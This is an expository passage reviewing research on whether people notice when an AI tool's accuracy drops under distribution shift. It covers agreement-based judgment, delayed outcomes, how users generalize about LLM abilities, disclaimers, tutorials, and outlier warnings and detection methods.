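The table shows how agreement changes when the tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, and how many cases a perfect observer would need to reach odds of 19 to 1 from agreement alone.

| User's own accuracy | Agreement before the drop | Agreement after | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 70% | 19 |
| 95% | 86% | 68% | 28 |
| 75% | 70% | 60% | 130 |
| 54% | 53.2% | 51.6% | about 5,700 |

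The last row uses the accuracy that Rechkemmer and Yin's participants reached on speed dates without help. Someone with that accuracy can learn almost nothing about the tool from whether it agrees with them. The calculation also assumes that users know how often they are right, and they often don't. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, the majority was wrong on 6 of the 20 dates that people felt sure about. Jones and colleagues, who chose questions that people tend to get wrong, found that 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

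Agreement is least useful when the shifted cases are the ones the user can't judge. At the imaginary clinic where 60% of photographs show unusual conditions, the doctor recognises the common conditions herself, so she can check the skin tool on those, and it agrees with her about 95% of the time. Then new patients arrive with rarer diseases, and the tool's accuracy on unusual conditions falls from 60% to 30%. Its overall accuracy falls from 74% to 56%, but it still agrees with the doctor on 95% of the cases she is sure about. If she judges it by those, she will go on trusting it on the unusual cases, where it is now wrong 70% of the time.

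Agreement can also mislead when the user and the model share an outdated assumption. If the criteria for a diagnosis have changed and neither the psychiatrist nor the model has caught up, they will confidently agree on the wrong diagnosis. Their errors are then not independent, so watching for longer will not help the psychiatrist notice the drop in accuracy.

Lu and Yin's third experiment, with 402 people and again no feedback, suggests that some users may ignore even a clear sign of trouble. The researchers varied whether people felt sure or unsure about the dates on which they agreed with the model, and about the dates on which they disagreed with it. Disagreements on dates people felt sure about lowered their reliance on the model if they also felt sure about the dates on which they agreed with it, but made no detectable difference if they felt unsure about those. This result is less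 secure than the others because the groups had agreed with the model at different rates, and the researchers had to leave out about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

### Faults in a working chatbot

Both of these studies used questions with two possible answers, but people who ask a chatbot to analyse a contract get a page of text in which some parts may be wrong. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance and law, which fifteen people used, five for each type of task. A hidden observer could alter the users' prompts so that the answers contained faults. The chatbot scored each user's trust in it from 0 to 1, based mostly on whether the user accepted each answer and partly on the user's ratings.

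The trust score did not change in 16 of 25 such degradations. This was true of both experts and non-experts. In the other cases, it sometimes fell and sometimes rose. It fell by an average of 0.068 over seven faults for people with a background in hiring, and rose by an average of 0.053 over six for people without a background in finance.

An unchanged score doesn't prove that someone missed a fault. The score depended mainly on a yes-or-no decision to accept the answer, and a user might notice a flaw and still find the answer useful. Some participants did notice faults. One person without legal training, for example, lowered their ratings right after an injected fault, and the score fell from 0.88 to 0.65. Participants also said that structure, clarity and tone affected how reliable an answer seemed, even when its content was correct, so a well-written answer may hide a fault.

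The study's measure of the chatbot's trustworthiness is weaker still. The observer judged how serious each fault was before the participant had seen the answer, and the software turned that judgement into a score using rules the researchers had chosen for their plausibility. Nobody measured the quality of the answers, so some of the 25 degradations may have been too slight to deserve a reaction. Participants did not learn the right answers, and their tasks did not shift away from the model's training data. With 15 people, the study is better evidence of what such software records than of how users in general behave.

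The chatbot also displayed a message whenever the user's score and its own score were far enough apart. If the user seemed too trusting, the chatbot asked them to check the output carefully because the system can make mistakes. On its own, this static warning left the user's score unchanged on 21 of 26 occasions. One likely reason is that the messages were so common, since the researchers' settings called for one at 103 of the 144 recorded steps.

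Ding and colleagues' software started with a score of 0.925 for the chatbot, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. The users' initial scores, calculated from a questionnaire, averaged 0.658, so the software classed all 15 people as too distrustful before they had asked anything. Its message for that condition said that the system performs well in general and that users can rely on it. The software was therefore encouraging people to trust the tool more because of a score from a different kind of task. Ding and colleagues call this a design flaw and recommend starting from evidence about the task itself.

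### Why outcomes come late or never

A user of the ship-classification aid learned the correct answer within seconds, but at work this often takes much longer. Lu and Yin mention college admissions and long-term investments, where years can pass before anyone can judge a model's advice. Suppose a firm handles 20 cases a month and learns each outcome after six months. If the tool's accuracy drops today from 90% to 70%, the firm will have handled 120 cases, with about 36 errors, before it learns the outcome of the first one.

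Users never learn whether some of the AI's answers were right. Jones and colleagues give the examples of historical and interpersonal questions, which may never be settled. Other outcomes are hard to interpret, since a job application can fail for many reasons besides bad advice. If outcomes mislead the user one time in ten, the user needs about 40 cases instead of 19 to notice the drop, the same number as when judging the tool by the opinion of someone who is right 90% of the time.

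Acting on the advice can also change the outcome. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false, or it may have been right and the treatment worked.

Outcomes are hardest to interpret when users see them for only some of their decisions. A college, for example, never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. Suppose a lender follows a tool's advice on 1,000 applicants, of whom 700 would repay a loan and 300 would not. At first the tool rejects 50 applicants who would repay and approves 50 who would not, so it is 90% accurate. The lender sees outcomes only for the 700 approved loans, and 650 of them, or 93%, are repaid.

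Then the applicants change, and the tool wrongly rejects 250 people who would have repaid while still approving 50 who will not. Its accuracy is now 70%. The lender sees that 450 of its 500 approved loans, or 90%, are repaid. That rate is only 3 percentage points lower than before, although accuracy has fallen by 20, and the number of bad loans hasn't changed. A perfect observer with only these records would need more than 500 approved loans to reach odds of 19 to 1 that the repayment rate had changed, and would have to know in advance how it was likely to change. The fall in approvals from 700 to 500 is easier to see, but it could just as well mean that the new applicants are worse risks. To tell the difference, the lender would have to approve some of the people the tool rejects.

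## How people use advice on unfamiliar cases

A user who doesn't notice that a tool's overall accuracy has dropped could still avoid most of the harm by recognising the cases it handles badly. For example, a doctor using a skin tool trained on adults only has to give its answer less weight when the patient is a baby.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, expected people to use AI advice well on unfamiliar cases. Earlier experiments had mostly taken their test cases from the same source as the training data, where the AI performs best and people have little to add. Liu and colleagues made half of their cases *out-of-distribution* (unlike the training data) and compared them with *in-distribution* cases, which resembled it.

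### Young defendants and short biographies

The researchers built a simple model for each of three tasks. The first two concerned people facing criminal charges in the United States. One model used the ICPSR dataset of 40,551 defendants to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release by being arrested again or missing a court date. Another used the COMPAS dataset of 7,214 defendants to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, BIOS, a model read a short web biography and chose among five professions: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor.

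To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers left part of each dataset out of training: defendants under 25 for ICPSR, defendants under 26 for COMPAS and biographies shorter than 281 characters for BIOS. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on the young defendants and 7 on the short biographies. The researchers looked for the cut-offs and the sample of test cases that produced the biggest gap, so these drops are not estimates of what would happen in practice. Leaving out an age group mainly changes the mix of inputs, so this is close to a covariate shift. *You'd Better Stop!*, a paper from the 13th ACM Web Science Conference, also concerns reliance under covariate shift.

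For each task, 1,296 American workers on Mechanical Turk, in six groups of 216, judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no AI help. The other five first practised on five or six examples with the model's predictions and coloured highlights showing which details had influenced them. Three of those five groups also saw the predictions and highlights while they judged the 20 test cases. Participants learned the right answers during practice but not during the test, and the on-screen help did not include an accuracy figure.

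The table compares the group that had no help with the model, on the same cases.

| Task | Cases | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 25 and over | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| ICPSR | under 25 | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 26 and over | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| COMPAS | under 26 | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 281 characters or more | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| BIOS | under 281 characters | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Participants also found the young defendants harder to judge, although they had not been trained on older ones. The test had equal numbers of each outcome, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Neither the participants nor the model did much better than that on the young defendants.

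### Lower agreement is not always lower reliance

In both recidivism tasks, people agreed with the model about 10 points less often on young defendants than on older ones. In the profession task, agreement was less than 4 points higher on the short biographies. People seem to have sensed that the model was weak on young defendants but missed that it was weak on short biographies.

But agreement also includes people who reached the same answer by themselves. In ICPSR, agreement fell in all six groups, including three that never saw the model's predictions during the test and so can't have been rejecting advice. Some drop is expected when both the person and the model get closer to guessing. If their errors were independent, the accuracies in the table would produce agreement of 54% on older defendants and 51% on young ones. The actual drop was bigger, perhaps because people and the model rely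 on the same signs, such as a long criminal record, which fewer young defendants have.

Among the groups who saw the predictions, the evidence for lower reliance is mixed. Agreement fell detectably in all three groups in ICPSR but in only one of the three in COMPAS. Agreement rose in the profession task, and the rise was detectable in one group.

It matters more whether people reject the advice that is wrong. In ICPSR, participants agreed with wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. But except in the group that had no help, they also agreed less often with correct predictions, so much of the change was a general drop in agreement rather than better detection of errors. In COMPAS, agreement with correct predictions did not differ detectably between young and older defendants, and agreement with wrong predictions was lower for young defendants in only some groups.

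The ICPSR model had never trained on young defendants. When it was wrong about one, participants who could see its prediction gave the same wrong answer more often than participants who had no help. Its advice led some people to make mistakes they would not have made alone.

People followed the model more on short biographies than on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short texts gave them too little information to feel sure of their own answers. That may be how participants felt, but people working alone were more accurate on short biographies (68.4%) than on long ones (63.5%). It was still reasonable to rely more on the model for short biographies, since it was right on 76.6% of them.

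### How people got closer to the AI

Liu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of people who had AI help with the accuracy of the AI alone. On familiar cases, every group scored below the model in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases. In ICPSR, four of the six groups scored slightly higher than the model, but none of these differences was distinguishable from chance, and one of the four groups had no AI help.

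Most of this narrowing came from the model's decline. In ICPSR, the model's accuracy was 13.4 points lower on young defendants than on older ones, while the accuracy of people working alone was 5.0 points lower. As a result, people were 7.5 points behind the model on older defendants but 0.9 points ahead on young ones. AI help made no detectable difference to participants' accuracy in either recidivism task, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. In the profession task, people were more accurate when shown the model's predictions, but still less accurate than the model.

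A small formula shows why people can catch up without noticing anything. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that a person corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrules. For a question with two possible answers, her accuracy is

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose a person using a model corrects 40% of its errors and overrules 10% of its right answers. If the model is 90% accurate, she scores 81% + 4% = 85%, which is 5 points worse than if she always followed it. If the model's accuracy falls to 60% and she behaves the same way, she scores 54% + 16% = 70%, which is 10 points better than the model but 15 points lower than her score before the shift.

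Recognising unfamiliar cases also helps only if the person is better at them than the model is. Using the accuracies in the table, and assuming equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar cases, a participant who recognised every unfamiliar case and ignored the model only on those would score 62.2% in ICPSR, compared with 61.7% for someone who always followed the model. In COMPAS she would score 60.0% instead of 60.8%, and in the profession task 76.3% instead of 80.4%.

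The crowdworkers knew little about criminal justice, and Liu and colleagues warn that they don't represent judges. An experienced judge might do better than 55.9% on young defendants, and would then gain more by overruling the model. The models were also much simpler than most current systems, so their errors are easier to explain to a user.

Interactive explanations did not solve the problem in this experiment. Some participants could change a defendant's age or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed, which might have helped them spot bad reasoning by the model. In the recidivism tasks, these participants were more likely to find the help useful than those who saw only highlights, but they were no more accurate and no better at resisting wrong predictions.

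### Guessing from answers already seen

Defendants and biographies come in a fixed format and are selected by someone else, whereas people who use a chatbot choose their own questions, often after seeing how it handled a few others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the way people generalize from the answers they have seen the *human generalization function*. It maps a question and the model's answer to a person's belief that the model will get another question right.

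The distribution of cases depends on the model, because people ask a model that impresses them questions they would never ask a weaker one. The researchers show that a more capable model can therefore be less accurate in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that A is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that B is good at mathematics in general. If she then gives A only arithmetic questions, and gives B equal numbers of all three kinds, A is 100% accurate and B is 67% accurate.

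Vafa and colleagues used a survey on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, to measure how people generalise. Each person first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey never named a model, so participants could not rely on its reputation or benchmark scores. The 16,347 questions came from two benchmarks covering 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning, and the researchers collected 18,972 pairs of estimates.

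For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. An answer about a television sitcom, for example, did not affect what they expected of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change someone's mind, and trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimate. That model predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. People also took difficulty into account. If the AI got a basic question about colour right, they learned little about its chemistry, but if it got that question wrong, they doubted its chemistry too.

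Some of these inferences failed when the researchers checked them against real models. Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It tracked three players' positions through a football match but failed an almost identical puzzle. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly but could not tell which of two short stories described something clearly morally wrong. In each case, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

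Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's beliefs matched what the models could do. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the person's belief that the model will be right, one question scores

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

The larger *α* is, the larger the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. An *α* of 1 suits a user who will use the model when she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right, and an *α* of 99 suits one who insists on 99%. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold, with 0.569, and Alpaca 7B, one of the smallest, scored lowest, with 0.466. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379, below Alpaca's 0.392. The researchers conclude that people can become overconfident in larger models after a short interaction, which makes these models a worse choice when mistakes have serious consequences.

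The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% threshold, on a sample of 500 question pairs. With *α* at 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, and a capable model gets few wrong. The scores imply that, on such questions, people's average belief in a right answer was a little over 60% for every model, large or small, so they had roughly the same trouble identifying the failures of all eight. A user who required 99% confidence would also not act on a belief of 60%, so the score counts some overconfidence that would never lead to a bad decision. The general argument still holds, because it requires only that people's guesses about where a model works be wrong in some places.

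### Easy for people, hard for the model

People judge other people by difficulty. A student who can solve a hard equation can presumably add fractions, and one who can't add fractions probably can't solve the equation. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, and call the habit *human projection*. In their model, the difficulty that a user attributes to a task for the AI is

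*λ* × (difficulty for people) + (1 − *λ*) × (true difficulty for the AI),

where *λ* lies between 0 and 1. At *λ* = 1 she goes entirely by what people find hard.

They tested the assumption with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured each question's difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong, which ranged from 0% to 92% and averaged 30%. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got more than 82% of the questions right. It failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, and difficulty for people explained 0.2% of the variation in its results.

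A hypothetical user illustrates the effect of projection with such a model. She thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. She expects a strong AI to get 99% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones right, and a weak AI to get 80% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right. After she sees one answer, Bayes' rule gives her the following expectations.

| What she sees | Chance that the AI is strong | Expected accuracy, easy questions | Expected accuracy, hard questions |
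|---|---|---|---|
| It fails an easy question | 5% | 81% | 32% |
| It fails a hard question | 22% | 84% | 41% |
| It solves an easy question | 55% | 91% | 58% |
| It solves a hard question | 73% | 94% | 66% |

Her reasoning would be sound if she were judging a human student. But this model is right about 80% of the time on easy and hard questions alike, so all four answers leave her expecting too much on the easy ones and too little on the hard ones. She will check its easy answers too rarely and may not ask it hard questions at all, even though those are where it could help her most. A failure on an easy question lowers her opinion the most, but it is no more informative about this model than a failure on a hard one.

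Dreyfuss and Raux report that participants in their laboratory experiments judged how hard a task would be for AI by how hard it is for people, which distorted their beliefs about AI and could lead them to use it when they shouldn't or avoid it when it would help. They also ran a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. When its answers were equally uninformative, those less similar to what a person would expect reduced trust more and made people less likely to use the AI again.

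In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched image sequences of people near railway tracks and rated how well an AI had spotted them. Missing somebody lowered the rating by about 30 points even when the person was barely visible, and by about another 12 when the person was easy to see.

Dreyfuss and Raux say that ChatGPT's flat results, which date from 2023, don't generalise to every model. In the Dutch word puzzles described earlier, projection would have worked well for Aya Expanse but led a user to underrate GPT-5.6 Sol.

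Distribution shift is likely to break the inference from a case's difficulty to the model's reliability, because it can make cases hard for the model without making them harder for people. The network that learned to tell stars from moons by their location failed on every star in a corner associated with moons, though a child could have labelled those pictures. A user who judges by difficulty would expect the network to be most reliable on them. She would catch the error if she looked at the picture, but she won't look if she checks only the cases that seem hard.

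### Error patterns that people can learn

Users might do better if they learned a model's weak spots from experience instead of guessing them from human ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn from experience where a model's *error boundary* lies, their term for the division between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong.

Their experiment was a game in which players had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin gave advice on each object, and players could accept it or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting paid off on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right about that object. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random,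 so players could not judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed. After every round, players found out whether they had chosen well.

On average, players came closer to the best possible strategy as the game went on. Bansal and colleagues follow one player whose AI adviser, Marvin, was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. She first learned to distrust small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones, learned to distrust those as well, and made another mistake on a small red one before she worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of her bad decisions came before round 45. Marvin's error pattern depended on two of the three features, which made it close to the simplest in the study.

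Players earned more when a single combination of features described the errors than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and round". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. If each feature has two values and the errors depend on two of the features, there are 12 possible patterns with three features and 60 with six. Learning was also easier when the pattern had no exceptions. Each condition had 25 players. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, so real users may learn more slowly than these results suggest.

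Whether a doctor can learn where a skin tool fails therefore depends partly on the kind of shift. If it fails on babies, the rule is simple and she can see when it applies. If it fails on photographs with a particular camera's colour balance, the rule is just as simple, but she may not know which camera took the photograph, so the errors will seem random to her. Bansal and colleagues note that this happens whenever the person and the model have access to different information. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, a network could identify the hospital system almost perfectly from the image, so a model's errors could follow a difference that radiologists had never thought to look for.

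The players also learned the outcome of every decision, which users of real tools often don't. A doctor who sees few babies could take years to learn even the simple rule.

People may also resist the idea that a tool can be good at some things and bad at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Participants also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own. Someone with these beliefs will take an error on a baby as a sign of the tool's general accuracy, or as bad luck, before considering that the tool might be less accurate on babies.

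### People as the safeguard

Relying on people to catch errors on unfamiliar cases makes most sense when a case is hard for the model but easy for a person. In the formula above, *c*, the share of errors the person corrects, could then be close to 100%. For example, a driver will see a pedestrian whom an automatic system has missed, even if she knows nothing about the system's training data.

She may see the error and still not act on it. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), a study of 175 adults, found that people trusted incorrect recommendations even on tasks they usually got right. In the chess experiment, too, participants followed a failing adviser although their own first choices had held up. In both cases, people could have judged better than they did, so *c* was lower than their skill alone would suggest.

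When cases are hard for both people and the model, as with the young defendants, people have less sound judgment of their own to use. Their accuracy fell less than the model's on those cases, but the two ended up level, barely better than chance.

Expertise should help because it makes a person more likely to be right when the model is wrong. But experts are also more confident about overruling correct advice, which raises *r*. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) reports that Alex Moehring of Purdue University gave AI help to fact-checkers and radiologists, with disappointing results. That work did not specifically test unfamiliar cases, but it weakens the assumption that professionals combine their own knowledge with a model's sensibly even on ordinary ones.

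Combining human and AI forecasts by a fixed formula avoids the problem of how people respond to advice, but a shift in the cases can still affect the formula. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted a formula that weighs a human forecast against an AI forecast, then applied it to a topic left out of the fitting. The results varied widely by topic. On questions about closing prices, the formula did better than one fitted to that topic, perhaps because it had more data. On some other topics, the relation between the human and AI forecasts was very different, which may be why the formula transferred differently there. A hospital that chooses how much weight its doctors should give a tool for one group of patients would therefore have to check whether the same weight suits the next group.

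## Whether warnings work

If people can't tell when an AI system is out of its depth, someone could tell them. Developers and researchers have tried notices, lessons and flags on single doubtful cases. A good warning makes people follow wrong advice less often without making them follow right advice less often. Take again an AI with accuracy *a* on two-choice questions, and a person who corrects a share *c* of its errors and overrules a share *r* of its right answers. If a warning raises *c* by Δ*c* and *r* by Δ*r*, her accuracy changes by

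(1 − *a*)Δ*c* − *a*Δ*r*.

When the AI is 90% accurate, the warning helps only if *c* rises more than nine times as much as *r*. If the warning only makes her more suspicious in general, so that both rise by 10 percentage points, she becomes 8 points less accurate when the AI is 90% accurate, 2 points less accurate when it is 60% accurate, and 2 points more accurate when it is 40% accurate. On such questions, general suspicion helps only when the AI is wrong more often than it is right.

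### General disclaimers

The most common warning is a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which appears whatever the user asks. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to errors by chatbots and similar systems. It finds that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

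Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu had medical students use ChatGPT to work out diagnoses, with or without the standard warning. The warning made no detectable difference to how the students took the advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic questions from the American law school admission test and on estimating numbers from images. In some settings, people over-relied on the model less when a disclaimer stayed on the screen, when the words the model was least sure of were highlighted, or when the advice implied an answer without stating it. But these measures mostly failed to make people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after choosing badly.

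In a third experiment, Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source before people read misinformation written by an AI. People's general trust in AI fell, but the false claims kept influencing their reasoning about as much as before.

These results are what one would expect from a notice that never changes. Because it appears beside both right and wrong answers, it can change how much people rely on the system overall but doesn't help them choose which answers to doubt. It also stays the same when the distribution shifts. The warnings in the CRiDiT chatbot had much the same weakness, and they usually left users' trust scores unchanged.

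A disclaimer could still help indirectly if it made people check. Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps that most experiments combine: doubting an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to act on it. Someone can doubt an answer and not check it, or check it and miss the error. Cues that make checking easier seem to do better than reminders that errors exist. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, while explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources help only when someone has already written down the right answer, which is rarely the case for a new photograph of a rash.

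Advertising can also undo the effect of a disclaimer. The company that prints the notice usually promotes the product too, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that claiming a tool is reliable encourages people to treat its answers as already checked. A Workado customer who read "98.3%" on the sales page would have had reason to think that mistakes were possible but would rarely happen to her.

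### Teaching people to find errors

Tutorials take longer than a notice and can show people what the errors look like. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, Chiang and Yin (2022) gave some participants a tutorial before they made decisions with a model's help on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases. Some tutorials were interactive, and some covered the particular model rather than machine learning in general. An interactive tutorial about the particular model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task, in situations where they could outperform the model. None of the tutorials changed how much weaker performers relied on it.

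The difference makes sense, because a tutorial can teach someone when to doubt a model but not what the right answer is. The tutorial therefore gave the least help to the people who were least able to judge the answer themselves.

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, had people practise finding a model's mistakes. Their 234 participants read hotel reviews and decided whether the writer had really stayed at the hotel. For each review they gave an answer, saw the AI's advice with coloured highlights on the words that had influenced it, and answered again. They judged ten reviews before the practice session and ten after, and the AI was right on eight each time. They never saw an accuracy figure. All the reviews came from one dataset, so there was no distribution shift.

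In the practice session, three groups worked through eight more reviews, in different orders. They said whether the advice was right and corrected the highlights, then learned whether they had caught the error. A control group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback. Nobody learned the right answers in the main task.

The practice made people worse at accepting good advice and no better at resisting bad advice, and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their own first answer was wrong and the AI was right, participants switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time after practising, down from 38%. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it 61% of the time, down from 64%. The change was largest in the group that saw the AI's worst performances first, whose members went from accepting 43% of the good advice that contradicted their own answers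 to accepting 29%.

The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but most of the falls in reliance were not. He and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the changes in all four groups, including the control group, so some of the decline may have come from fatigue or the second set of reviews. The experiment provides good evidence that this kind of practice doesn't help, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

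The practice set may itself have misled people. To show the AI's strengths and weaknesses evenly, the researchers chose eight reviews and included four on which its advice was wrong, although it was wrong on only two in ten elsewhere. Both before and after the session, participants underestimated the AI, guessing that it had been right on about 5.8 reviews out of ten instead of eight. A lesson built around errors teaches people to recognize them, but it also shows errors far more often than they occur. To avoid this, a trainer also has to tell people the true error rate, which she may not know after a distribution shift.

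### Disclosing a particular weakness

A developer can also disclose a weakness and leave people to judge when it matters. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK and a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Each participant rated 15 predictions. For every photograph, they saw a melanoma score, a map of the regions that influenced that score, and a reliability score measuring how closely the image resembled the training data.

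The participants received one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the model was confident
- two examples in which it was unsure
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the prediction a great deal, though the lesion is the same

The last of these is close to a warning about distribution shift, since photographs taken at home differ from clinical ones in these ways. All participants also learned the system's overall accuracy in everyday terms, but not the right answers. The photographs came from the model's held-out test set, so participants never encountered the shift they had heard about.

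Only the introduction with the demonstration reliably affected how people rated the individual predictions. Their trust ratings differed from those of people who had seen no examples, but not detectably from those of people who had seen the same two examples without the demonstration. Only the second comparison isolates the disclosure, so the effect may come from the examples and demonstration together. The researchers found no effect on the general trust questionnaire at the end after they adjusted for differences between the groups, such as how trusting people were to begin with.

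Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than what they had been told in the introduction. They sorted the photographs into five sets of 15, with different numbers of model errors. The set of photographs accounted for an average of about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the model's actual performance, and the introduction added about 3%.

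The measure itself produces part of that gap. Someone who rated every prediction at 70 out of 100 would be 17 points too high for a set with 8 right answers out of 15 and 3 points too low for a set with 11, so the set would explain much of the variation in this measure even if nobody had noticed anything. In the raw ratings, which don't have this problem, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%. People's judgments showed no sign of becoming more accurate over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which predictions were right.

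The study also measured trust, not reliance, because participants rated the predictions without making diagnoses themselves. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. The study shows at most that a disclosure can change what people think of a prediction.

### Flagging unusual cases

A more specific kind of warning appears only on the cases that need it. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, studies such warnings for numerical predictions, which people can adjust up or down instead of accepting or rejecting. The researchers call in-distribution cases *inliers* and out-of-distribution cases *outliers*. The AI makes larger errors on outliers, so people should adjust its predictions more for outliers than for inliers. The researchers expected people to adjust both by similar amounts,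 which they call *naïve adjusting behaviour*.

For example, suppose a dispatcher uses an AI to predict delivery times. The AI was trained on trips of up to 30 kilometres, and its forecasts are on average 2 minutes too short for those trips and 20 minutes too short for much longer ones. If she handles only one kind of trip, she can settle on adding 2 minutes for short trips or 20 for long ones. If she handles both and adds 11 minutes to every forecast, her estimates will be on average 9 minutes too long for short trips and 9 minutes too short for long ones.

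In the first experiment, people who saw a mixture of inliers and outliers did not distinguish between them enough. Their predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones than those of people who saw only inliers or only outliers. People who saw only outliers predicted them much better, so the mixed group struggled because they had to switch between two ways of treating the AI.

The second experiment added a *warning* when a case's feature values made it an outlier and an *endorsement* when they made it an inlier. The warning reduced participants' distance from the best prediction by 35% on average, the endorsement by 28%, and the two together by 49%. If the two experiments are comparable, people with both messages were still about 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who faced only one kind of case, so the messages removed most of the extra error.

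Adding the endorsement is useful because an ordinary warning tells the dispatcher to make a large correction to the long trips but doesn't tell her to leave the short ones nearly alone. If she has been adding 11 minutes to every trip, the short ones are half of her problem. In the terms used for yes-or-no questions, a warning is meant to raise *c* and an endorsement is meant to lower *r*.

A warning based on the range of the training data also flags cases just outside that range, which the AI may still handle well. A 31-kilometre trip is one kilometre outside the dispatcher's range, and the AI probably handles it almost as well as a 29-kilometre trip. If the warning makes her add 20 minutes, she does worse than if she had never seen it. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues call such cases *fringeliers*, data points with features just outside the training range. In their third experiment, warnings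 and endorsements remained robust when fringeliers were present.

Range checks are easy to run and suit data that come as a short list of numbers. They would have flagged every young defendant in the experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan, but the flags would have helped little, because people judged those cases about as badly as the models did. They check each feature separately, so they miss odd combinations, such as a 30-year-old with 25 years of work experience, if both numbers occur in the training data. Like any check on inputs alone, they can't detect a pure concept shift. They also require the training data, or at least each feature's minimum and maximum, which a company that buys a model may never receive.

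### Detecting unfamiliar images and sounds

Checking value ranges doesn't help with photographs, because a picture of a car and a picture of a mole both consist of pixels with values from 0 to 255. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) compared three methods that instead look at how a neural network processes an input. They used health models that classify skin lesions from photographs, lung conditions from sound recordings, and Parkinson's disease from the movements a phone records.

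One of the methods uses the *Mahalanobis distance*. The network turns each input *x* into a list of numbers, f(*x*). For each class, such as melanoma, the training examples form a cluster with average *μ* and spread *Σ*, and the squared distance of a new input from that cluster is

(f(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (f(*x*) − *μ*).

For a single number, the squared distance is the square of how many standard deviations it lies from the cluster's average. An input at 16 is 3 standard deviations from a cluster with average 10 and standard deviation 2, so its squared distance is 9. The first method flags an input that is far even from its nearest cluster. The second checks whether correlations between the network's internal features stay within the limits seen during training. The third uses only the network's final outputs.

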